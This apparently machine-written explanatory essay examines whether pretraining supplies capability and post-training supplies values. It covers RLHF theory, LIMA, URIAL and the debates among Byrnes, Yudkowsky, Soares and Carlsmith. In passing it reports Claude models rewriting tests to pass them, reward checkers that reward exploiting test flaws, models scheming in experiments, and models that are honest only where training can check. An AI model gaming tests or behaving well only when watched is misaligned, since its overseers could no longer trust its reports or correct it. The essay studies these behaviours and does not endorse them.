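# Why pretraining and post-training do not divide into capability and motivation

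## How language models are trained, and the belief that skills come first and values second

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is to come next. Software generates a passage by picking a likely token, adding it to the text, and running the model again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use models of this kind.

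Developers train language models in two broad steps. In pretraining, which usually takes longer, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and completes tasks. Many people who write about AI hold a two-stage picture, in which a model gets its capability from pretraining and its motivation from post-training. A more pessimistic version, the thin-layer claim, holds that post-training adds only a thin layer of values to a system whose understanding has already formed.

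### Pretraining and mid-training

Developers now pretrain on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of web pages, books, code and other documents, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has post-trained several open models. They collect ten to twenty times that amount and filter it down. At each position in a document, the model gives some probability p to the token that comes next, and the penalty, or loss, is −log p. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token one chance in two and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Training nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

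When pretraining starts, the parameters are random and the model outputs gibberish. For the model to assign a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", its parameters have to hold that fact in some form. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) points out that the same is true of the structure of an argument or people's emotional reactions. The model therefore picks up a good deal of knowledge about human beings during pretraining, though nobody put it there on purpose.

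A model that has had pretraining but no post-training is called a base model, and it continues documents. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that model, returns one sentence naming Bush and a second with the dates of his two terms. Both models can supply the fact, but only the post-trained one responds to the words as a question and stops when it has answered. Small base models can stray further from the prompt. When the University of New Mexico's teaching staff gave an 8-billion-parameter base model from Mistral the instruction "List three causes of World War I", it produced what looked like a page from a homework-help website, with user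 names, ID numbers and timestamps, but no causes.

Most developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The model continues to predict text with the same loss, but on a smaller, carefully selected body of data. This stage can contribute a lot. According to 张's summary of a 2026 podcast in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, estimated that mid-training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text brought a model 80% of the way to its final form after reinforcement learning. Mid-training is hard to place on either side of a two-stage division because it uses the method of pretraining, but its data often anticipate the tasks of post-training.

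### Post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, so that it answers a prompt rather than continuing it. The data are prompts paired with good answers written by people or by other models. The loss is still −log p, but summed over only the answer's tokens, so the main change from pretraining is the text. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3 in 2024 used about a million, by Lambert's count.

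Demonstrations show the model good answers but do not rank them, and preference training fills that gap. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing fit for a six-year-old. One response speaks of the Apollo program culminating in a lunar landing. Another tells of a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate, and a rater (a person or, often now, another AI model) picks the one about the rocket. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives every response a score r. They fit the scores so that

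P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function: equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The language model then writes responses of its own, and training shifts it toward

maximum of: average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model).

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model that entered this stage, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. This stage produces a model whose responses are recognisably direct, neatly formatted and attentive to the user.

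Reinforcement learning on tasks, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses problems whose answers can be checked automatically, so no one has to judge the responses. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with the correct one; for a programming problem, it runs tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) documents this stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The reasoning models' attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Compared with the same models after DPO, this stage added 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and 5 to 6 on tests of complex reasoning. Commercial tasks are longer still. In a Microsoft AI production run cited in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*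 (Lambert, 2026), the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns. After enough of this training, a model that could already answer a question can work through a long job with tools.

Few developers run these stages just once each, in order. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, by fine-tuning it on reasoning examples, applying reinforcement learning, fine-tuning again on the model's own filtered outputs, and then applying reinforcement learning again. By 2026, several developers were training specialist models and distilling them into one.

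### Capability, disposition and motivation

A car mechanic can tell what is wrong with an engine by listening to it. That is a capability, something a person or model can do when set to do it. This mechanic also tends to recommend more repairs than the car needs when customers know little about cars. That is a disposition, a tendency that holds across situations where several actions are possible. He may do it because he wants the money, or because he is overcautious and dreads sending out a car that breaks down. Either would be a motivation, meaning whatever makes him pursue some outcomes over others. Nobody could tell which it is from a single invoice. They would have to see what he does when extra repairs earn him nothing. Similarly, researchers can test a model's capabilities and observe its dispositions, but they have to infer its motivations.

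The gap between understanding what people want and caring about it is central to worries about advanced AI. A mechanic who knows what his customers want can serve them well, but if he doesn't care about them, he can use the same knowledge to add charges they won't question. Likewise, a model might accurately represent what its users and developers want and still pursue something else. The better it understood them, the better it could behave when it seemed to be under test, so good conduct in tests would be weak evidence about its aims. If the two-stage picture is right, safety depends on what the later stage adds. If the thin-layer claim is also right, a little more training, or a situation unlike the training examples, might remove the values and leave the skills intact.

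### Where the picture came from

The best-known version of the thin-layer claim is a cartoon of two shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* that were bred as servants, developed minds of their own and rebelled. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces the cartoon to the Twitter user TetraspaceWest, who drew it in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out. One shoggoth represents GPT-3, OpenAI's base model. The other represents GPT-3 after RLHF, and is the same creature holding up a tiny smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

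On 5 February 2023 another user, anthrupad, drew the version that most people have seen and labelled its parts. Most of the drawing is a huge body, which stands for pretraining under its technical name, unsupervised learning. A small human face represents supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF is just a smiley on the end of a stick, with the note "cherry on top". The labels turned a joke about ChatGPT into a diagram of training, in which each stage has its own part of the drawing and the parts for the later stages are tiny.

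A rather different reading was already in circulation. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus had argued in the essay *Simulators* that a base model resembles a simulator of its training text, able to produce many characters and identical to none of them. Such a character, with traits and aims, is now usually called a persona. The blogger Scott Alexander joined this to the shoggoth in January 2023: punish the simulator for bad characters and it ends up simulating one good one, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Here post-training selects a character whose material came from pretraining, which is hard to square with the idea that values arrive second. (Whether anything acts behind the character at all was in dispute by March 2023.)

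The academic version came later in 2023, in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* by Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on just 1,000 examples, and it followed instructions well. From this they drew the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" had no precise definition, so supporters and critics could each test something different.

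Another problem with using LIMA to support the thin-layer claim is that its hypothesis is about formats. "Alignment" in the paper's title means getting a model to respond usefully to users, and its best-known result concerned how well a model follows instructions after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. That result did not settle what the model would do when a user's interests conflicted with some other outcome. The belief that skills come first and values second makes it easy to confuse a thin layer of format with a thin layer of values.

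The term "post-training" probably encouraged this belief too, because it was linked to good behaviour from the beginning. It came from OpenAI and first gained wide public notice with GPT-4 in 2023, in a passage, quoted by Lambert, about a "post-training alignment process".

### What is true in it

The belief is right about the order. Llama's base model had learned who was president in 2006 before anyone showed it how an assistant talks. Pretraining also uses far more data, with trillions of tokens compared to perhaps a million demonstrations and a million comparisons in post-training. Even the long reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model updated the model on only 18.7 billion tokens. The RLHF formula includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, so post-training's changes are small partly by design. The picture is also useful to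 engineers. Lambert holds that the base model sets the ceiling on performance and that post-training has mostly been the work of reaching it, although he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

Post-training teaches models both skills and values, often in the same run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code, and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things models learn in the reinforcement-learning stage.

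That stage is also no longer small. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 owed much to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on models they had already pretrained. In June 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis still judged that AI labs generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the same firm, wrote that reinforcement learning was producing major gains in capability.

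The most recent estimate for the leading developers, also from SemiAnalysis, covers Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Lambert showed it in a talk in November 2026. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% of their compute to 7%, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. These figures come from outside the companies, and those for the later quarters are estimates. They cover all of the companies' compute, so they do not show the split for any one model. A base model can be used for several rounds of post-training, in which case the compute used to pretrain it is counted only once.

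Cursor reports on its *Composer* page that 85% of the compute behind its coding model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That percentage includes further text prediction, so the share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower.

Direct measurements of post-training's share of compute exist only for open models, and they are much lower. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues recorded 96,561 GPU-hours of preference training and reinforcement learning, about 8% of the total. The shared base took 1.12 million, including a first round of fine-tuning. For the plain instruction-following version, post-training after the shared base was well under 1% of the total. Reinforcement learning took 17% of the whole project's compute, including experiments and failed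 runs.

Olmo 3 had a far smaller budget than a frontier model, which may matter here. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports on models of 20 to 680 million parameters, each given a fixed amount of compute to split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it on pretraining, but the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew. These models are far smaller than GPT-6, but the trend fits the industry estimates.

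Post-training's share also depends on whether compute is measured in chip time or arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who splits chip time equally between the two does only a third of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning. So "more than half" is a fair estimate of post-training's share of training compute at the two leading companies in late 2026, but the margin of error is wide, and nobody outside the companies can give the figure for a particular model.

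Even an exact compute figure would be a poor measure of how much a model learns at each stage, because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at problems rather than updating the model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating attempts consumed 87% of the energy used in post-training after the shared base, and the chips that update the model sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the next batch.

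## What theory says about separating skills from values by training stage

People who call post-training a thin layer are usually making more than one claim. They may mean that it uses a small share of the compute, that it comes late, that its effects are easily removed, that the model had no leanings before it, or that it taught the model nothing new. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

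### Five claims under one name

| Claim | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A model understands the world, including what people want, before it has values | A base model that already leans consistently one way as soon as it understands a choice |
| Quantity | Post-training supplies far less data or information than pretraining | A measurement that puts the two on a similar scale |
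| Depth | A little more training, or an unusual prompt, undoes what post-training did | Trained dispositions that survive such pressure as well as skills do |
| Independence | Pretraining leaves motivation open, so post-training can fill in any values | Two models with the same post-training that behave differently because their pretraining text differed |
| Exclusivity | Post-training adds no capability | A task that the post-trained model can do and the base model cannot, however many attempts anyone can afford |

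The claim about order is the safest of these claims and the least informative. A medical student learns anatomy before she treats a patient, but we can't tell from her timetable how much she will care about patients, or whether she cared before she enrolled.

Most pictures of training are claims about how much each part contributes. At the NeurIPS conference in 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. In *Lecture 5* of the RLHF Book, Lambert applies the comparison to each stage of language model training.

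It is hard to test whether values are shallower than skills, because further training can erase both. If a few hundred examples remove a model's politeness, that is weak evidence that values in particular are shallow unless its arithmetic survives the same training.

The claim that post-training is shallow is also in tension with the claim that pretraining leaves motivation open. If post-training is a layer that comes off easily, something else must determine what the model does once that layer is removed. If that something is a set of tendencies from the pretraining text, then pretraining did not leave motivation open. Both claims can be true only if a base model's tendencies are too scattered to count as motivation. Some people believe this, but it is a substantial claim about base models, and the shallowness of post-training does not support it.

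### Both objectives score skills and values together

The pretraining objective treats skills and values alike, whereas one would expect it to distinguish them if one stage taught skills and the other taught values. It scores only the probability that the model gave to the next token. Giving a one percent chance to the last line of a proof brings the same penalty as giving a one percent chance to a jealous husband's next move in a novel. To predict people, the model has to predict what they pursue. Given the words "I'm cold", a base model may well continue with the speaker putting on a coat. That is already a small piece of goal-directed behaviour, and a developer who connects the model to tools can turn the prediction into an action.

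Post-training scores whole responses, again with a single number. The rater's preference for the story of the special rocket rewards both knowledge of the Apollo program and consideration for a six-year-old. A checker that runs tests on a program rewards programming skill, but it equally rewards any tendency to get the tests to pass, including by exploiting a flaw in them. Lambert notes in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* that replacing the reward model with a checker leaves the reinforcement-learning loop the same. Supervised fine-tuning also uses the same loss function whether an example demonstrates long division or tact.

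So the training objectives don't separate skills from values. A developer can still choose data that mostly teach one or the other, but the separation then comes from the data rather than the training stage.

### What reward training does to a starting model

The RLHF objective, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution. Li and Liu (2026) use this solution in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* to examine what post-training can and cannot change.

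Write x for a prompt and y for a complete response to it. Then p0(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that response, and q(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives it. R(x,y) is the reward for the response. As before, β (a number greater than zero) sets the size of the penalty, and KL is the average of log[q(y|x)/p0(y|x)] over the new model's responses. The task is to find the q that maximises

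Σ q(y|x) R(x,y) − β Σ q(y|x) log[q(y|x)/p0(y|x)],

where Σ adds up over all possible responses. The probabilities must also sum to 1. To impose that, add the term λ[1 − Σ q(y|x)], where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number whose value the constraint will fix. At the maximum, a small change in any one q(y|x) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each is zero:

R(x,y) − β{log[q(y|x)/p0(y|x)] + 1} − λ = 0.

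Solving for q(y|x) gives

q(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) · exp(−1 − λ/β),

where exp(a) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. The last factor is the same for every response, so all it does is make the probabilities sum to 1. Calling it 1/Z(x) leaves

q*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where the star marks the optimum. In words, the best new model is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) disappears if we compare two responses, a and b:

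q*(a|x)/q*(b|x) = p0(a|x)/p0(b|x) × exp([R(x,a) − R(x,b)]/β).

The odds after training are the odds before training, times a factor that depends only on the reward advantage and β.

On a hard mathematics problem, the starting model might write a correct derivation 1% of the time, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. The checker gives 1 for a correct derivation and 0 for anything else. If β = 0.2, the odds are multiplied by exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148. The new odds are 148 to 99, so the probability of a correct derivation rises to about 60%.

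Suppose the starting model corrects a user's factual mistake 30% of the time and otherwise goes along with it. Raters slightly prefer the correction, by a reward difference of 0.2. This multiplies the odds of a correction by exp(0.2/0.2), about 2.7, so they rise from 30 to 70 to about 82 to 70, or 54%. If the starting model corrected the user half the time, the same reward would raise the rate to 73%. If raters instead preferred agreement by 0.2, corrections would fall from 30% to 14%.

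Producing a derivation is a skill and correcting users is a disposition, but the same formula applies to both. The result depends on what the starting model already did and on how strongly the reward favoured the alternative. The skill improved far more here because the checker's scores favoured correct derivations much more strongly than the raters' scores favoured correcting users.

The exponential also explains why a behaviour can seem to appear from nowhere. Doubling β to 0.4 gives the correct derivation a probability of 11%, and halving β to 0.1 gives it more than 99%. Someone who saw only the usual answers of the base and finished models might conclude that training had installed a new behaviour, when it had made a rare one more likely.

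Supervised fine-tuning fits the same form, at least in theory. If a response is ten times as common in the demonstrations as in the starting model, then matching the demonstrations has the same effect as giving that response an extra reward of β × log 10, or 0.46 when β is 0.2. Li and Liu caution that fine-tuning doesn't compute this reward, but the equivalence is still a good reason to doubt that demonstrations and rewards have fundamentally different functions.

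### Where the formula stops

The formula gives the best possible trade-off between reward and movement, so the numbers in the examples are what an ideal optimiser would reach. Real training may fall short because developers run it for a limited time, estimate rewards from a limited number of attempts, and can only adjust billions of shared parameters rather than set each probability directly.

p0 is whatever model entered the stage, and in most pipelines that model has already had supervised fine-tuning. The starting odds then reflect both pretraining and earlier post-training, and the formula cannot separate the two.

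A more serious limit is that the formula solves for each prompt separately, so it does not connect a correction about geography with a correction about medicine. A real network uses the same parameters for both, so training on one may change the other. Most of what people want to know about a model's values is how far such changes spread. A model that corrected users only on the prompts in its training set would not be honest in any useful sense. The formula also cannot account for emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad misconduct.

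The formula also breaks down for behaviour that the model never samples. If p0(y|x) is zero, then q*(y|x) is zero whatever the reward. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. If training draws sixteen attempts at each problem, a behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once on about 15% of problems, while one with a one-in-a-million chance appears on about one problem in 62,500. Until the behaviour appears, the checker cannot reward it.

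### Accessible support, elicitation and creation

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it also gives some probability to every possible response, including a correct proof of any provable theorem if the proof fits in a response. Since a base model "could" produce any response in this sense, Li and Liu define accessible support as the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call post-training elicitation when it makes behaviour already in the set more likely, and creation when it brings new behaviour into the set.

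They picture the base model's behaviour as a landscape. Some behaviour, including much instruction following, formatting and style, lies in basins, where the model produces it reliably in ordinary use. Rarer behaviour, such as the 1% derivation, lies in the tails. It seldom appears in a single attempt but turns up among many, so developers can recognise it by sampling the base model repeatedly, as pass@k tests do. Other behaviour sits behind barriers because reaching it takes a long run of unlikely steps. For still other behaviour, the base model has no material at all, so a developer has to bring in new information or change how the model learns.

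You can't tell which of these is happening from the name of the training method. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty may only make outputs that were already possible but rare more common. Supervised fine-tuning can extend what a model can do if the examples come from a stronger model or a search that uses a lot of compute. It can also do this if a mathematician gives the model hints until it solves a problem, and the developer then trains it on the solution with the hints removed. The loss is the same as in ordinary imitation, but the training adds something the model could not find by itself.

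Li and Liu allow that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities. They credit the components around the reward, such as search that keeps promising partial solutions, checkers that reward intermediate steps, and tools that return new information. Their paper argues for a way of framing the question and reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that there is no single agreed way to estimate accessible support. What counts as accessible depends on the budget, so a laboratory that can run a million attempts may classify the same result differently from one that can run a hundred.

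Whether training has created a behaviour also depends on what counts as one. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. Its chance of a complete solution is one in 10^20, so nobody will ever sample one. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. On Li and Liu's definition this is creation, because a complete solution was previously out of practical reach. But Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has used this kind of case to argue that going from 10% to 95% on steps the model already knew is hardly a new way of solving the problem. Both descriptions are accurate, so the exclusivity claim can't be tested until someone specifies whether a behaviour is a single step or a complete solution.

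Li and Liu write about capabilities, but their distinction extends naturally to dispositions. Pretraining text is full of people who flatter, object, confess, refuse, cheat and apologise, so a base model can easily produce single acts of almost any disposition, while it may not be able to complete a two-hour programming job. By this measure, shaping values looks more like elicitation than teaching long tasks does. If post-training creates anything, it is therefore more likely to be a skill than a value, which is awkward for the view that pretraining supplies capability and post-training supplies motivation.

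The question about units comes up again, however, because a disposition is a pattern across situations. A model that corrects each mistaken user 30% of the time will almost never correct a hundred in a row, so the fact that honest answers are within reach does not show that an honest character is. The formula leaves open whether a base model contains whole characters or only scattered acts that post-training has to assemble. The answer depends on how behaviour generalises.

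### Byrnes's argument from imitation

Byrnes argued in July 2026 that imitation still accounts for most of what language models are. He grants that reinforcement learning on tasks matters a great deal in practice, since companies would not pay for it otherwise, but he considers imitation's contribution far larger.

Part of Byrnes's argument is that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than pretraining does. Every token of pretraining text provides some information, but a pass or fail at the end of a long attempt provides at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Over an Olmo 3 attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, whereas a pretraining token that the model had given a one-in-four chance carries two bits. For much longer tasks, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that reinforcement learning yields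 less than one bit per million generated tokens, and roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same amount of computation. Byrnes concludes that even if reinforcement learning took half the compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

He also counts what he calls bits of selection, one for each doubling of the probability of success at a task. For example, if random typing would succeed with a probability of 10^−100, imitation raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%, then imitation contributed about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. The numbers are invented, but the proportion would be similar for most tasks that a base model can sometimes do. This is the same calculation as the 1% derivation, except that it also counts the base model's contribution.

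Byrnes also cites the text in which models reason before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the outcome, so reinforcement learning does little to keep that text readable, and we might expect a model built mainly by reinforcement learning to drift toward strings of arbitrary tokens. Current models' reasoning can be odd, but it is still recognisably human writing. Byrnes takes this as a sign that imitation still dominates.

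The argument covers aims as well as skills, because imitating people means reproducing what they want and how they go about getting it. On this view, a model has human-like tendencies before anyone trains it to be an assistant. He expects reinforcement learning on tasks to dilute these tendencies, because it rewards whatever gets a high score. If he is right about where the tendencies come from, the independence claim is wrong, because pretraining supplies a good deal of motivation and some of the later training weakens it.

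He divides training into imitation and reinforcement learning, rather than pretraining and post-training. He counts supervised fine-tuning as imitation, and thinks DPO usually has more in common with imitation than with reinforcement learning. If one company trains a model on reasoning that another company's reinforcement learning produced, he counts that as reinforcement learning, even though the method is imitation. These choices are sensible because he wants to find out where behaviour originally came from. But they mean that his conclusion is a reason to favour human text over rewards, and a much weaker reason to favour one training stage over another.

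### Information content is not importance

Critics accepted most of the arithmetic but questioned what it showed. Some of a model's capacity goes to storing facts like which pastry a particular bakery is famous for, which have no bearing on whether anyone can trust the model. A complete reinforcement-learning script fits in about 500 lines of Python. A model's goals and general ways of reasoning might likewise take up very little information and still decide almost everything that matters.

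If a base model can play a flatterer and a plain speaker equally well, one bit is enough to determine which of them users will meet. Twenty bits can pick one character out of a million. In the disposition example above, raising the rate of corrections from 30% to 54% takes a KL of only 0.18 bits on that prompt, compared with 3 bits for the mathematics. The small number of bits is therefore no evidence that trained values are unimportant, and only weak evidence that they are shallow.

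Byrnes partly conceded the point. He had written that an hour of computation spent on reinforcement learning should contribute far less to capabilities than an hour spent on imitation, and he changed this to say that the hour of reinforcement learning conveys far less information. But he did not accept that pretraining supplies only trivia. He replied that the bakery is an unrepresentative example, and that the model that learned about it also learned that cold people put on coats.

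The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that such figures are ceilings on what a model could learn from each signal, and that training may not reach them. In particular, much of what pretraining could teach may be details that nobody needs. Spending decisions suggest the same, because if developers put a large share of their compute into reinforcement learning, they must expect the last dollar spent there to improve the model about as much as the last dollar spent on pretraining. Byrnes explains this by arguing that reinforcement learning makes a small change in just the abilities that companies care about, and that the only cheaper way to get that change is to copy a model that already has it.

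Even specialists find the efficiency of reinforcement learning surprising. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge calls the mismatch between the information argument and the results "profoundly mystifying". He looks for an explanation in the ratio of useful signal to noise at each stage of training. Until an explanation has been well tested, bits per token are a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning changes a model.

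The argument from readable reasoning also has a weakness, because a model's reasoning can stay in English while the process that selects each sentence changes a lot, and the English may leave out the considerations that decided the answer. Similarly, a chess master's notes may use ordinary words and moves while the judgement behind them is far beyond most readers. Byrnes responded that the text could stay readable through some change of this kind but not through a total transformation. That seems right to me, but a change in what a model is trying to do could fall well short of a total transformation.

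### Text predictors with extra training, or reinforcement learners with a head start

Another reply is that a frontier model is now better described as a reinforcement-learning system that started from a text predictor than as a text predictor with some post-training. Before language models, reinforcement learning did badly in rich domains, because a system that acts at random almost never does anything worth rewarding. Pretraining solved this problem by supplying concepts. Researchers did something similar in the early days of deep learning, when they used unlabelled data to give networks a good starting point. Once the system has these concepts, rewards can take it beyond its examples, as self-play took AlphaGo beyond human Go players.

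Defenders of the older description answer by counting training signals. Pretraining provides one signal per token, while reinforcement learning may provide only one per thousand tokens or more. To give a model as many signals from rewards as from text, a developer would have to spend about 99.9% of training on reinforcement learning. But this argument works only if all signals are equal, an assumption the bakery example undermines. The count is also hard to reconcile with the noticeably different personalities of assistants from different companies.

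Much of the disagreement arises because the two descriptions answer different questions. The text predictor is the main place to look for the source of a model's concept of honesty, while the rewards are probably the first place to look for why it cheats on a programming task. Neither description implies that skills come from one stage and values from the other. In the reinforcement-learning description, post-training supplies a growing share of the skills, so skills cannot come only from pretraining.

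### The veneer view of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known pessimistic account of what underlies an assistant's good behavior. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that modern methods can really train only for "nice surface behavior". Underneath, they expect a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce helpful behavior in ordinary conditions.

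*Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* discounts human-like behaviour by comparing the model to an actress who watches many drunks in a bar until she can imitate any of them on request. Learning to do this doesn't make her drunk. The argument is that pretraining similarly gives a model the ability to play many people without giving it any of their motives. This is a careful form of the independence claim because it accepts that the human material is in the model but denies that it drives the model's behaviour.

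They add that a performance is better evidence of ability than of motive. An actor who plays a villain may be kind, but an actor who does two hundred push-ups on stage is strong. So when a model schemes in an experiment, they infer that it can scheme but remain unsure whether it wanted anything. They are equally cautious about good conduct, and they don't claim to know that there is a single hidden agent behind the role. They think it may not even make sense to speak of "the preferences" of models as of mid-2025.

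Yudkowsky and Soares think some effects of post-training run deep. They discuss Claude models that rewrote tests to pass them, and guess that training for code that passes tests gave the model a preference for passing tests, strong enough to interfere with its role as an honest assistant. If so, post-training put intended values such as niceness near the surface and unintended ones deeper down. The cartoon of a small mask on a large monster leaves out the unintended values that post-training adds.

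Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive, whereas a pretrained model has concepts of honesty and harm that further training can use. He still finds it plausible that models will have some alien motives, but he denies that strange behaviour on some inputs establishes catastrophic behaviour on the inputs that matter. He also thinks people who count every failure as evidence should count the many ordinary successes too.

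People with different expectations can interpret the same evidence very differently. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a reporter that he was the only person it had ever loved. Yudkowsky and Soares list this among the signs of an inhuman psychology. Byrnes, who believes Microsoft built the chatbot without any reinforcement learning, sees it as a very human kind of craziness.

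Suppose the reward formula applies to whole patterns of behaviour as well as single responses, and compare a model that is honest everywhere with one that is honest only where training can check. If the two behave identically in training, they earn the same reward. The formula then multiplies their odds under the starting model by exp(0), which is 1, so training leaves those odds unchanged. Carlsmith's point gives some reason to think that the odds favour recognisably human motives, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange motives to fit the training just as well and to be far more numerous. More reward of the same kind cannot favour one motive over another if both fit the training equally well. The odds depend on what pretraining produced and on how a real network generalises from the cases that training covers.

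## Whether the base model could already do it: tests by sampling and light adaptation

To test whether post-training created a skill or elicited one the base model already had, researchers can give the base model limited help: a better prompt, a few examples to train on, or many attempts at the same problem. If it then does as well as the post-trained model, the skill was there before post-training.

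A success is stronger evidence than a failure, which may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or sampled enough times. But even a success can mislead, because the prompt or training examples may have taught the model the ability being tested. Three examples of polite answers can hardly teach a model chemistry, but ten thousand worked chemistry problems might.

The design also suits capabilities better than dispositions. One correct proof in 64 attempts is evidence that a model can do the proof, but a model that refuses to help a poisoner only once in 64 attempts is not cautious.

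### A thousand examples, or three

The classic case is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the others in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. It also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

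The model was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved toxic or malevolent requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when the intent was implicit.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models to act as assistants without training them further. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens before the user's question, consisting of a description of a responsible assistant and three sample exchanges. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 with URIAL, compared with 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. The weaker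 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version.

The safety scores are awkward for the two-stage picture. When Lin and colleagues gave the smaller Llama 2 base model harmful requests in a bare template, it scored 1.57 out of 5. The three examples, one of which is a kind but firm reply to a user who wants to torture a friend, brought it to 4.29. Eight examples brought it to 4.97, and the RLHF version scored 5.00. If a prompt that brings out a skill shows that the skill came from pretraining, then a prompt that brings out good conduct shows the same about the conduct. (Good scores on 200 test requests do not show how the conduct would hold up under sustained pressure.)

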